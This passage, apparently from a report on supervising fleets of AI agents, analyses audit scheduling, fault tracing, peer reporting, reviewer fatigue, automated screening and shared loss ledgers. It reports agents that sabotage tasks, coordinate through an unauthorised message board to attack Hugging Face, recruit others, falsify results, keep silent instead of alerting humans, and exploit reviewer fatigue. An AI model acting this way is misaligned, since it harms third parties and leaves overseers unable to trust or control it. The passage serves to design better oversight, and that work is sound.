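The order of a rotation matters too. Suppose the fleet runs five versions of a model, with 20 agents on each, and an update makes all 20 agents of one version bad. If the supervisor audits one agent of each version every round, the first flag comes after 1.4 rounds on average. A rotation that finishes one version before starting the next takes nearly 8 rounds, because it leaves each version unaudited for 16 rounds at a time. Both are much faster than the 19 rounds it takes to flag a fault in a single agent.

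Some faults appear only in certain kinds of work, so the supervisor should spread audits across tasks and instructions as well as versions. Five versions doing four kinds of task make 20 combinations, which a supervisor doing five audits a day can cover in four days.

### Faults that travel with the work

A good agent can produce bad work if another agent gives it bad information. If a purchasing agent records the wrong bank account for a supplier, the invoicing agent will pay the wrong account. An audit may then flag the invoicing agent, but repairing that agent won't correct the account number. The reviewer has to trace the error to its source, and the supervisor has to consider how far each agent's errors can spread.

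*BRA-Audit* does this for agents that work together on one task. Its software draws a graph of the work so far, with a point for each message, result or tool call and an arrow from each point to everything that used it. Each output's weight, as described earlier, is the time since the last audit of the agent that produced it, multiplied by the output's reach, counting the output itself.

For every output, the software then adds the output's own weight to the weights of all the earlier work that reaches it without passing through an audit. The sum of these totals is the cumulative unchecked exposure. An output that many others use is counted once for each of them.

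In an example with four agents, A passes its work to B, B to C, and C to D. The supervisor's software audited all four in the last round, so they differ only in how many later agents their work reaches.

| Agent | Weight of its output | Unchecked weight reaching it | Exposure removed by auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
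| D | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The total exposure is 30, and auditing B removes the most of it. Agent A's work reaches further, but an audit of B covers the work of both and still protects C and D. The software chooses B, recalculates the other values and repeats this until it has used up the audit budget. Here, it chooses A next. If C had gone five rounds since its last audit, its weight would be 10 and the software would choose C first. In the last round, the software always includes the agent that produces the final result.

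An auditor then reads all the work done since the previous audit point that led to the chosen output. If the work is sound, later audits can start from there. If not, the system blocks the output, undoes whatever depended on it and runs that part again.

In the experiments, a fifth of the agents had instructions to sabotage the task. The experiments covered the coordination benchmark described earlier, 150 logic questions, and a task in which agents develop research ideas. Sabotage lowered scores from 0.92 to 0.39 on the logic questions and from 0.90 to 0.38 on the research task.

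| Outputs audited | Score on logic questions | Score on research task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| 40%, chosen at random | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| 40%, chosen by BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 0.902 |
| 60% | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 0.897 |

Choosing audits by exposure worked better than choosing them at random, but on the logic questions the difference was only six questions out of 150. The number of audits mattered more. Auditing 40% instead of 20% raised both scores by at least 0.10. Going from 40% to auditing everything added little on the logic questions and nothing on the research task. On runs without sabotage, it also raised the false alarm rate from about 5% to 12% on the logic questions and from about 6% to 16% on the research task.

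Both parts of the weight helped. On the coordination benchmark, leaving out the time since the last audit lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.76, and leaving out the reach of an output lowered it to 0.79.

The auditor in all these tests was a language model, which could read long stretches of work for the price of the tokens, whereas a person would run out of time. The groups had 4 to 16 agents, and the lowest audit rate was 20%, four times the rate in the running example. With fewer audits, each one has to cover more work, which probably lowers the detection probability. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what five human audits could achieve among 100 agents, but the method of choosing between agents could still be useful. A supervisor can estimate without software which agents use whose work, and give priority to those whose output many others rely on.

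Faults are also harder to trace when part of the work happens outside the supervisor's organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share rules or nobody is in charge. A supervisor can follow an error through the whole graph only in the first case. If a purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent, the supervisor cannot trace an error into the supplier's system, so the purchasing agent is the last point at which an audit can stop an error from outside.

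### Agents that report on one another

Agents that work together read far more of each other's output than one person can, so their reports on colleagues could help the supervisor decide where to audit. Suppose an agent reports a bad colleague with probability 0.3 in a round and a good one with probability 0.01. A report then multiplies the odds that the colleague is bad by 30, which raises a probability of 0.05 to 0.61. A flag from an audit multiplies the odds by 7.

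However, agents' reports help only if someone reads them. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* describes an experiment in which 100 agents worked on proofs of mathematical conjectures. Some of them complained about fraudulent proofs, but nobody monitored the complaints during the run, and the fraud continued.

The paper studies whether audits can teach agents to report unsafe work. In its game, each task has several witnesses, and any of them can stop the task by reporting it. The agents share a reward for completed tasks, whether or not the tasks are safe, so a report reduces the whole team's reward, including the reporter's. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work.

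Training may leave the team silent even if the fines make reporting the best policy. Suppose the unsafe tasks are worth 1 in total, the expected fines for complete silence are 1.5, and each task has four witnesses. Complete silence then earns −0.5 and complete reporting earns 0. But if all the agents follow one policy and start to report 1% of the time, each task has four chances of being stopped. The team loses about 0.039 in task reward and saves only 0.015 in fines. Its total falls to −0.524, so training pushes the team back towards silence.

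In this example, training leads to reporting only if the agents already report more than 28% of the time. To make a silent team start reporting, the fines would have to exceed the number of witnesses times the value of the tasks, which is 4 here.

Giving the witnesses of each task separate policies reduces the number of audits this takes. The auditor can then concentrate on one group of agents until its members do better by reporting, whatever the other agents do. Their reports stop the tasks they witness, so the other agents have less to gain from staying silent, and the next group needs fewer audits.

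The paper tested this with small neural networks, not language models. Each of the 24 test cases had 64 agents and 128 tasks, and every run began with agents that had learned to stay silent. The reference allocation concentrated audits group by group, as just described. Coalition audits instead maximised the smallest ratio of expected fines to task rewards across all groups of agents that might stay silent together. All allocations had the same budget.

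| Allocation | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs out of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 57.4% | 22 |
| Coalition audits | 99.6% | 0 |
| Equal audits for every agent | 99.98% | 0 |

A run counted as successful if the agents stopped more than 99% of unsafe tasks and completed at least 90% of legitimate ones. The reference allocation lowered unsafe completion by 42 percentage points compared with coalition audits (95% confidence interval 38 to 46), but more than half the unsafe tasks still went ahead. With four times the budget, the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

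### False reports

Strong penalties for silence can also teach agents to report legitimate work. In one variant of the experiment, the agents initially reported 5% of the time and the auditor had four times the usual budget. With the reference allocation, the agents stopped almost every unsafe task. But in all 96 runs with four witnesses per task, they also stopped nearly all the legitimate tasks. This did not happen in the 96 runs with eight witnesses, and the experiment does not show why.

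False reports can also exhaust the supervisor's time. If each of 100 agents makes one false report every 20 rounds, checking them takes all five audits a day. A bad agent could cause the same problem deliberately by accusing good ones. The supervisor should therefore treat reports as evidence instead of checking every one, give more weight to agents whose earlier reports proved correct, and limit how many audits any one agent can trigger. Ten reports from copies of one model may provide little more evidence than one, because the copies may share a misunderstanding.

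Reporters may need protection as well. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study employees who report their organisation to a trusted auditor. If an audit soon follows, the organisation may work out who reported it. Richter and Kusner compare four ways to choose the next organisation to audit:

- greedy auditing picks the one with the most reports since its last audit, and so protects nobody;
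- uniform random auditing ignores the reports, and so reveals nothing about them;
- randomised response picks at random most of the time and otherwise follows the reports;
- private counting adds random noise to each organisation's number of reports and picks the highest.

Under their measure of protection, δ, watching the audits can raise an organisation's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed a particular report by at most δ/2. Richter and Kusner prove that, with this protection, the probability that randomised response chooses the most-reported organisation is at most δ higher than chance. With 100 organisations and δ = 0.1, it chooses that organisation at most 11% of the time, compared with 1% for random auditing.

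Private counting does much better when one organisation has many more reports than the rest. In simulations with invented data, it left about as many reports waiting as greedy auditing did, while randomised response left far more. But the method needs many reports. For δ = 0.1 and 250 audit decisions, the formula adds noise with a standard deviation of at least 7 reports to each count. In a fleet where an agent rarely receives more than two or three reports, the choice of which agent to audit would be almost random.

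A supervisor of AI agents can usually protect reporters more easily by reading logs without telling anyone than by adding noise. Noise is useful mainly when others, such as the agents' vendors, can see which agents the supervisor audits. It does not protect against false reports, because private counting is still most likely to select the target with the most reports, true or not.

### The Hugging Face incident

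In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately on a test of computer security skills. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to deceive the software they believed would grade them.

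Random audits might well have missed the agents that used the board. METR puts the number of agents launched at tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, about 4% used the board. The board appeared on the evening of July 8, and the attack began early on July 11. Three rounds of five random audits in that time would have had at most about a 35% chance of flagging any of these agents, assuming the running example's detection probability of 0.7.

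Sampling by task would have improved the odds of flagging a participant. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. If the participants were spread over the tasks in the same way, 15 audits of agents with unsolved tasks would have had up to an 85% chance of flagging at least one participant.

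An audit of a participating agent would probably have led to a flag, because many agents wrote in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI later ran its automated reviewer on some of the logs and found that the reviewer would have flagged many dangerous actions. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight and about its own product.

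A reviewer who read a single log would have learned that the board existed, but not how many agents used it or who directed them. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with one coordinating agent. The coordinator's instructions often passed through other agents first, so a reviewer who read only the last agent's log could not have traced them to their source. Some agents also ruined their own runs in experiments that helped the others, and a reviewer who audited only one agent could mistake such a run for an ordinary failure.

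The response to a flag is therefore as important as the flag. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw one agent using an earlier message board during training. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents set up a new board on July 8. A supervisor who had only repaired the flagged agent would have left the rest in contact. Repairing 1,200 agents at five a day would take 240 days. Reading the board would have been a much better use of the next audit, because the board connected all the agents involved.

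Clean audit results from before the attack would have been of little use. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. If agents turned bad independently at a drift rate of 0.01 per round, it would take 229 rounds for 90% of them to do so. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it considered an action unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to go and set a six-minute deadline. When agents can influence each other, the supervisor should raise the estimated probability that an agent is bad if it has been in contact with a bad one, even if that agent passed an audit the day before.

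The same model can also behave very differently under other instructions. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A supervisor who audited the copies that serve customers and found no problems would therefore have learned little about the copies in the test.

Agents that cooperate are also harder to deter, because one can take the risk while the others benefit. Suppose a violation gains 1 for each of ten agents, and only the agent that commits it can lose 20. The audit probability needed to deter that agent rises from 0.07 if it counts only its own gain to 0.71 if it counts the whole group's. Cooperating agents can choose a member with little to lose to commit the violation. METR describes recruiters on the board that sought out agents near the end of their runs and persuaded them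 to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

Logs were not completely reliable either. Agents had falsified results in about 7% of those METR examined, although every case it saw was a small test. There were more than 1,000 very long logs, too many for METR to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident, and spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits. METR says such AI analysis is often unreliable, and a model may overlook the same things in a log as the copy that produced it. Counts based on this analysis, such as the 7%, are therefore rough, and METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher.

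Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. But *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* notes that METR found no attempt to alert a human in the logs it reviewed. If each of 1,200 agents had even a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, at least one alert would have been almost certain. Their silence was therefore either close to universal by design or caused by something they shared, such as their training or the lack of an obvious way to reach a person. A supervisor can at least remove that last obstacle by giving every agent a way to report and checking the reports each day.

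## Reviewer capacity, fleet size and irreversible harm

Checking agents' reports, confirming flags and tracing faults to their source all take time from the reviewer who does the audits. The calculations so far have kept the detection probability d at 0.7 regardless of the reviewer's workload. If extra work makes the reviewer less careful, adding audits can reduce the number of bad agents caught.

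### Detection that falls with load

A simple model of this effect is:

d = d0 × exp(−B/B0)

Here d0 is the detection probability of a reviewer with almost nothing to do, and B0 sets how quickly detection worsens as the number of audits B rises. If every agent has the same probability b of being bad, the supervisor catches b × B × d0 × exp(−B/B0) bad agents a round on average. Each extra audit adds a chance of catching a bad agent but makes the other audits slightly less likely to detect one. The average number caught rises until B = B0 and then falls, because its slope has the same sign as 1 − B/B0.

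With d0 = 0.9 and B0 = 20, the detection probability at five audits a round is 0.7, as in the running example. The table uses these values, along with b = 0.05 to calculate the number caught and a round-robin of 100 agents to calculate the delay.

| Audits a round | Detection probability | Bad agents caught a round | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 19 rounds |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 13 rounds |
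| 16 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 12 rounds |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 13 rounds |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 19 rounds |

Going from 10 audits to 20 doubles the work and the false alarms but catches only 0.06 more bad agents a round. Each flag also becomes weaker evidence. At 20 audits, with f still at 0.1, a flag raises a belief from 0.05 to 0.15, rather than to 0.27. The best number of audits is therefore well below B0 if the supervisor's time has other uses.

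The total caught peaks and then falls only if a heavier load weakens every audit of the day, as it would if the supervisor split the same hours into more and shorter audits. Sixteen audits in an eight-hour day leave 30 minutes for each, whereas a full log of an AI research agent took annotators 75 to 150 minutes. If tiredness builds up during the day, only the later audits suffer. They still catch something, so the total levels off but doesn't fall, and the supervisor should audit the most suspicious agents first.

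Extra reviews can still do harm in that second case if harmless work comes first in the queue. Turan (2026) simulates this for approvals in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Software scores the risk of each of 125 actions by a coding agent and sends those above a threshold to a simulated human reviewer. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 as actions to block. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first few reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until reliability reaches 20%.

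| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the human reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation in which no person reviewed the actions, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The simulation shows that a reviewer who tires in this way can do better with fewer reviews, but a supervisor cannot use it to determine how many reviews are too many.

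In the same model, an attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue. Suppose fatigue begins after 25 reviews and an attacker submits 50 harmless actions before a malicious one. If the software sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the reviewer has a 40% chance of approving the malicious one. If it sends 26%, the attack has no chance of succeeding until there are about 100 harmless actions. A supervisor who does a fixed number of audits is less exposed to this attack than one who must answer every request, because agents can't increase the number of audits.

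Turan also measured how far three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, agreed about what is risky. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. If human reviewers differ as much, some apparent misses and false alarms are really disagreements about what counts as a bad agent, and a written standard would remove more of them than giving reviewers a rest.

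### What people miss when they check an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used an AI coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests did not reveal. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

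Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. If a supervisor audits each agent once every 20 rounds and each audit has a 39% chance of catching a bad agent (d = 0.39), flagging one would take about 41 rounds on average, compared with 19 at d = 0.7. The supervisor might feel equally confident in the audits at either detection rate.

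In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but the checks in only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other means. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have. A list of the specific mistakes to test for would probably improve an audit more than an instruction to look carefully.

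Even some experienced developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who made that assumption missed the hidden defects.

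The detection rate also varied widely, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. These rates don't transfer directly to an audit, because the participants were finishing their own small tasks and spent only about six minutes on tasks where they missed the defect. But the variation is a reason to estimate d separately for each kind of agent and each reviewer.

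Rare faults are probably even harder to catch. In laboratory search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary how often defects occurred, and two thirds of their tasks contained one. They did find weak evidence that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

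In a fleet where 1% of agents are bad, a supervisor doing five random audits a day audits a bad agent about once every 20 working days and raises about ten false alarms in that time. A detection probability measured on a test set with many faults is therefore likely to be too high for such a fleet. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* likewise argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, but it is a position paper and reports no measured miss rates.

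The paper's most useful suggestion is to plant known errors in agents' work and check whether the reviewer finds them. If the reviewer misses one, the response can be a break, a change of task or more training. If 1% of agents are bad, planting one fault in every 25 audits uses 4% of the audits and raises the share that contain a fault from 1% to about 5%. After a year, 50 planted faults would give an estimate of d with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The estimate covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and it will be too high if the reviewer can recognise planted faults.

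Quick feedback may also help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing their earlier results. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, but their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. After each audit, a supervisor could rate how thorough it was by their own usual standard, and repeat the least thorough ones.

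### How the budget must grow with the fleet

Under round-robin, the average detection delay is N/B × (1/d − 1/2), so B must grow in proportion to N to keep the delay constant. To match the running example's average delay of 19 rounds, a fleet of 1,000 agents needs 50 audits a round, which takes ten people doing five audits each.

With only five audits a round, each of 1,000 agents would wait 200 rounds between audits, and a bad agent would go unflagged for about 186 rounds on average. At a drift rate of 0.01, about 69% of the fleet would be bad at any time, compared with 16% in the fleet of 100. This is because 1,000 good agents produce ten new bad ones a round, while five audits can correctly flag at most 3.5.

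Working faster helps only a little. With the fatigue curve above, one person auditing 100 agents can shorten the delay to about 12 rounds at best, by doing 16 audits a day. The delay grows in proportion to the fleet, so even with more than three times as many audits, that person could supervise only about 150 agents before the delay returned to 19 rounds.

Some goals do not require more audits as the fleet grows. If sixty random audits confirm no faults, they put an upper bound of about 7% on the share of bad agents, whether the fleet has 100 agents or 10,000. Widespread faults are also equally easy to find at any fleet size. If an update makes 10% of agents bad, five random audits per round have a 30% chance each round of correctly flagging at least one of them, provided the audits err independently. One person can therefore watch a very large fleet for common faults, but cannot find every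 agent that goes wrong for reasons specific to that agent.

By contrast, the share of agents that a fixed number of audits can deter falls as the fleet grows. With the gains and penalties used earlier, five audits could deter 70 agents, which is 70% of a fleet of 100 but 7% of a fleet of 1,000.

### Harm that comes before the audit

Detecting a bad agent quickly doesn't help if it has already done all its damage. Suppose an agent does all its damage two rounds after turning bad, for example by deleting a database. If the supervisor audits agents in a fixed rotation that reaches each one every 20 rounds, the audit falls within those two rounds 10% of the time and detects the problem in 70% of those cases. The rotation therefore prevents about 7% of the damage. Choosing five agents at random each round prevents 6.9%, so the order of the audits makes almost no difference.

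More generally, if the damage comes w rounds after an agent turns bad, and w is no longer than the rotation, the share prevented is:

d × w × B/N

Perfect audits would raise the 7% only to 10%. Preventing half the damage at d = 0.7 would take 36 audits a round. If the damage takes only hours, as in the two-hour data exposure at Meta, a daily audit will nearly always come too late. Agents can also act together quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so less than three days after their new message board appeared.

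The supervisor can improve these odds by concentrating on the agents that can do irreversible damage. If only ten of the 100 agents can, auditing four of them each round covers each one every 2.5 rounds and prevents 56% of the damage. The one remaining audit per round covers each of the other 90 agents once every 90 rounds, which may be worthwhile if their mistakes are easy to undo.

Delaying irreversible actions has a similar effect. If new payments are held for five days, the damage occurs seven rounds after an agent turns bad instead of two, and round-robin over all 100 agents prevents about 25% of the damage. The hold also makes every legitimate payment five days late, so it suits large or unusual payments better than routine ones.

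### Automated screening

Software that screens every agent each day can direct a small number of audits much better than a rotation can. If 1% of 1,000 agents are bad, and the software flags 90% of bad agents and 5% of good ones, it will flag 9 bad agents and 49.5 good ones on average, or about 58 in total. A supervisor with five audits can check only five of them.

About 15% of the flagged agents are bad, compared with 1% of the fleet. Five audits of flagged agents therefore catch 0.54 bad agents a round, whereas five random audits would catch 0.035. If each bad agent does its damage after two rounds, screening raises the share of damage that audits prevent from 0.7% to about 10%. The other 90% or so still happens because most flagged agents are waiting for an audit.

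How the supervisor should handle the queue depends on why the false alarms occur. If they are independent from day to day, requiring flags on two days in a row leaves 8.1 bad agents and 2.5 good ones, and two days of audits can cover nearly all of them. But software that wrongly flags an agent today will probably do so again tomorrow. In the extreme case, the same 50 or so good agents raise an alarm every day, and a second flag adds no information. The supervisor can then audit each of them once and ignore that alarm from them afterwards, but may miss a real fault that triggers the same alarm.

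Software can also act on its own flags, for example by stopping a flagged agent from making payments until someone has audited it. This prevents damage the agent could otherwise do while waiting for an audit. But it also restricts about 50 good agents on the first day, and the supervisor needs 12 days to audit all 58 restricted agents. If different agents raise false alarms each day, the queue never empties and the supervisor has to lift most restrictions without an audit.

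The software never flags some bad agents. If every audit goes to a flagged agent, those agents' faults can last indefinitely, so at least a few audits should remain random.

### Reviewing what an agent is unsure about

An agent's own stated confidence can serve as the screening signal. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure how much human review this takes to reach a reliability target. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence, and verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a human. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

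R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the human gets right. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target. They then used the other half to test whether the 95% lower confidence bound on R reached the target of 76%.

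Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts right without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Cases sent to a human | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Cases a day that five reviews can support | 13 | 17 |
| Lowest h at which the system still meets the target | 0.81 | 0.68 |

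By the same formula, a human would have to review about 48% of cases, chosen at random, for either system to reach the 81% target. Using confidence to choose cases therefore saves a substantial amount of work, and saves more for the system whose confidence better predicts its errors. But even Sonnet 5 would need about 30 reviews a day if each of 100 agents produced one verdict a day.

The weakest part of this result is the assumption that human reviewers get 90% of cases right, since Chatrath and colleagues did not test any reviewers. If the true figure were 75%, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but GPT-5.4 would not. The comparison between systems is also rough because each system's confidence scores take only certain values, which limits the available thresholds. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five different values and met the target only by sending every case to a human. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked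 its verdicts better than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but it needed human review of 62% of cases, compared with 34% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold was far stricter than necessary.

Stated confidence helps a supervisor of persistent agents to find honest mistakes, but a compromised agent can claim to be certain about everything. The review rate also does not reflect how costly each mistake is. An error that an agent is confident about counts the same in a large payment as in a small one, unless the supervisor adds a separate limit on severe failures, which the method allows.

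### Agents that ask for help

An agent that knows it lacks information can ask the supervisor before it makes a mistake. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study how several agents should share one person's answers. In each period, there is a fixed probability that the person is available to answer one question. Each agent can search old records for the missing information, ask the person, or do work that does not depend on the answer. The aim is to minimise the combined burden of delays, searches, interruptions and demands on the person's time.

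An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a question sooner than one without, because the person can answer while the agent works. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added, even though every agent behaves optimally. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well agents use a person's time.

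No score calculated from one agent's state can tell the person whom to answer first in every case. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, which is more urgent. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free to help C. Since the choice between A and B depends on C, a supervisor cannot simply rank questions with a score like the Whittle index for scheduling audits, which scores each agent independently of the rest of the fleet.

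The proposed policy estimates the cost of each task on its own, then adds the extra cost that each pair of tasks causes by sharing one person. If neither task in a pair can continue without an answer, this extra cost is the smaller of their two delay costs divided by the person's chance of being available. For example, with delay costs of 4 and 1 and a 50% chance of availability, the extra cost is 2.

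In 864 invented cases with three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was 18% lower than when agents always asked the most urgent question first, 29% lower than when each agent searched once before asking, and 31% lower than when they asked in random order. Accounting for how pairs of tasks delay each other helped more in larger groups, reducing cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

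Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out purchasing tasks, with a program standing in for the person. When searches were costly and the person was available only a quarter of the time, the proposed policy cost 11.2% less than the one that ignored shared delays. The savings varied greatly across the ten groups of tasks in that setting. When searches were costly and the person was always available, the two policies cost the same.

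These savings assume that every answer is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess. Agents often fail to notice that they lack something, as when the coding agent in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment presented defective code as finished work. A compromised agent has no reason to ask for help. Requests for help can reduce honest mistakes, but their absence is not evidence that an agent is good.

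Answering questions also takes time away from audits. If each of 100 agents asks one question every five rounds and each answer takes ten minutes, the supervisor spends 200 minutes a day on questions, about as long as two of the five audits. An agent can also use questions to keep the supervisor busy, as in Turan's simulated attack, so each agent should have a question limit.

### Limits on what agents may do

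When neither audits nor requests for help can come in time, the supervisor can limit how much damage is possible. A separate limit for each agent is not enough if many agents act at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000. Their owner is willing to risk losing $250,000 a day. A warning of rising prices prompts all the agents to try to buy at once. Each order is within its agent's limit, but the total exceeds the owner's limit.

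Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's solution is a ledger that all the agents share. Before each order goes ahead, the software adds to the ledger an estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund. It refuses the order if the total would exceed $250,000. In the simulation, the estimate is 52% of the order's value, which the actual loss exceeds only 5% of the time. A $15,000 order therefore adds $7,800 to the total, so the limit allows 32 such orders.

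| Agents | Average loss with separate limits, relative to the owner's limit |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times |

With the shared ledger, the average loss was about 0.48 times the owner's limit at every fleet size. With 50 agents, the loss stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. The ledger is the only one of the four remedies whose protection does not weaken as the fleet grows or the reviewer tires.

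Stopping the fleet after losses appeared worked less well. Under a rule that halted all the agents once the observed loss reached the limit, the final loss was 1.03 times the limit if losses were observed immediately. With a delay of one twentieth of the trading day, it was 2.2 times the limit. An audit several days later would have come after the whole rush of orders.

The ledger protects the owner by refusing work. It let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and routine orders afterwards had to wait until the budget was renewed. A rogue group of agents could also use up the budget and block the rest. When each group had its own smaller budget, 89% of an innocent group's orders went through, up from 48%. Letting a human approve up to 50 exceptions a day restored 93% of the orders after the rush and added $75,000 of possible losses. But a supervisor with time for five audits would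 have to approve those 50 exceptions with little thought, which brings back the problem of fatigue.

A more basic objection is that the ledger depends on accurate estimates. When it charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When agents worked together to pass off final payments as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Estimates can also fail in a crisis. When the event that made everyone buy also cut the share of money recovered from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed a safe total. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose that trusted software, never the agent, classify each action and charge any unknown type at the highest rate.

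All of these figures come from simulations with invented orders. The evidence that agents act together is better. In a public benchmark, agents doing different jobs read the same planted instruction, and an average of 84% of them took the same outside action. Financial losses are also easier to handle than harms with no agreed price, such as a leaked customer record or a lost reputation. For those, the supervisor may need a separate limit for each kind of harm, or an outright ban on some actions.

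Limits don't identify bad agents, so how long the losses last still depends on the audits. If the owner divides $250,000 a day equally among 100 agents, each can lose at most $2,500 a day, and a bad agent that uses its whole allowance costs about $47,500 in the 19 rounds before an audit flags it. With five audits a day and a fleet of 1,000, the delay is ten times as long but each agent's allowance is $250, so the loss per bad agent stays about the same. However, the larger fleet has more bad agents, and $250 may be too little for good agents to do their jobs.
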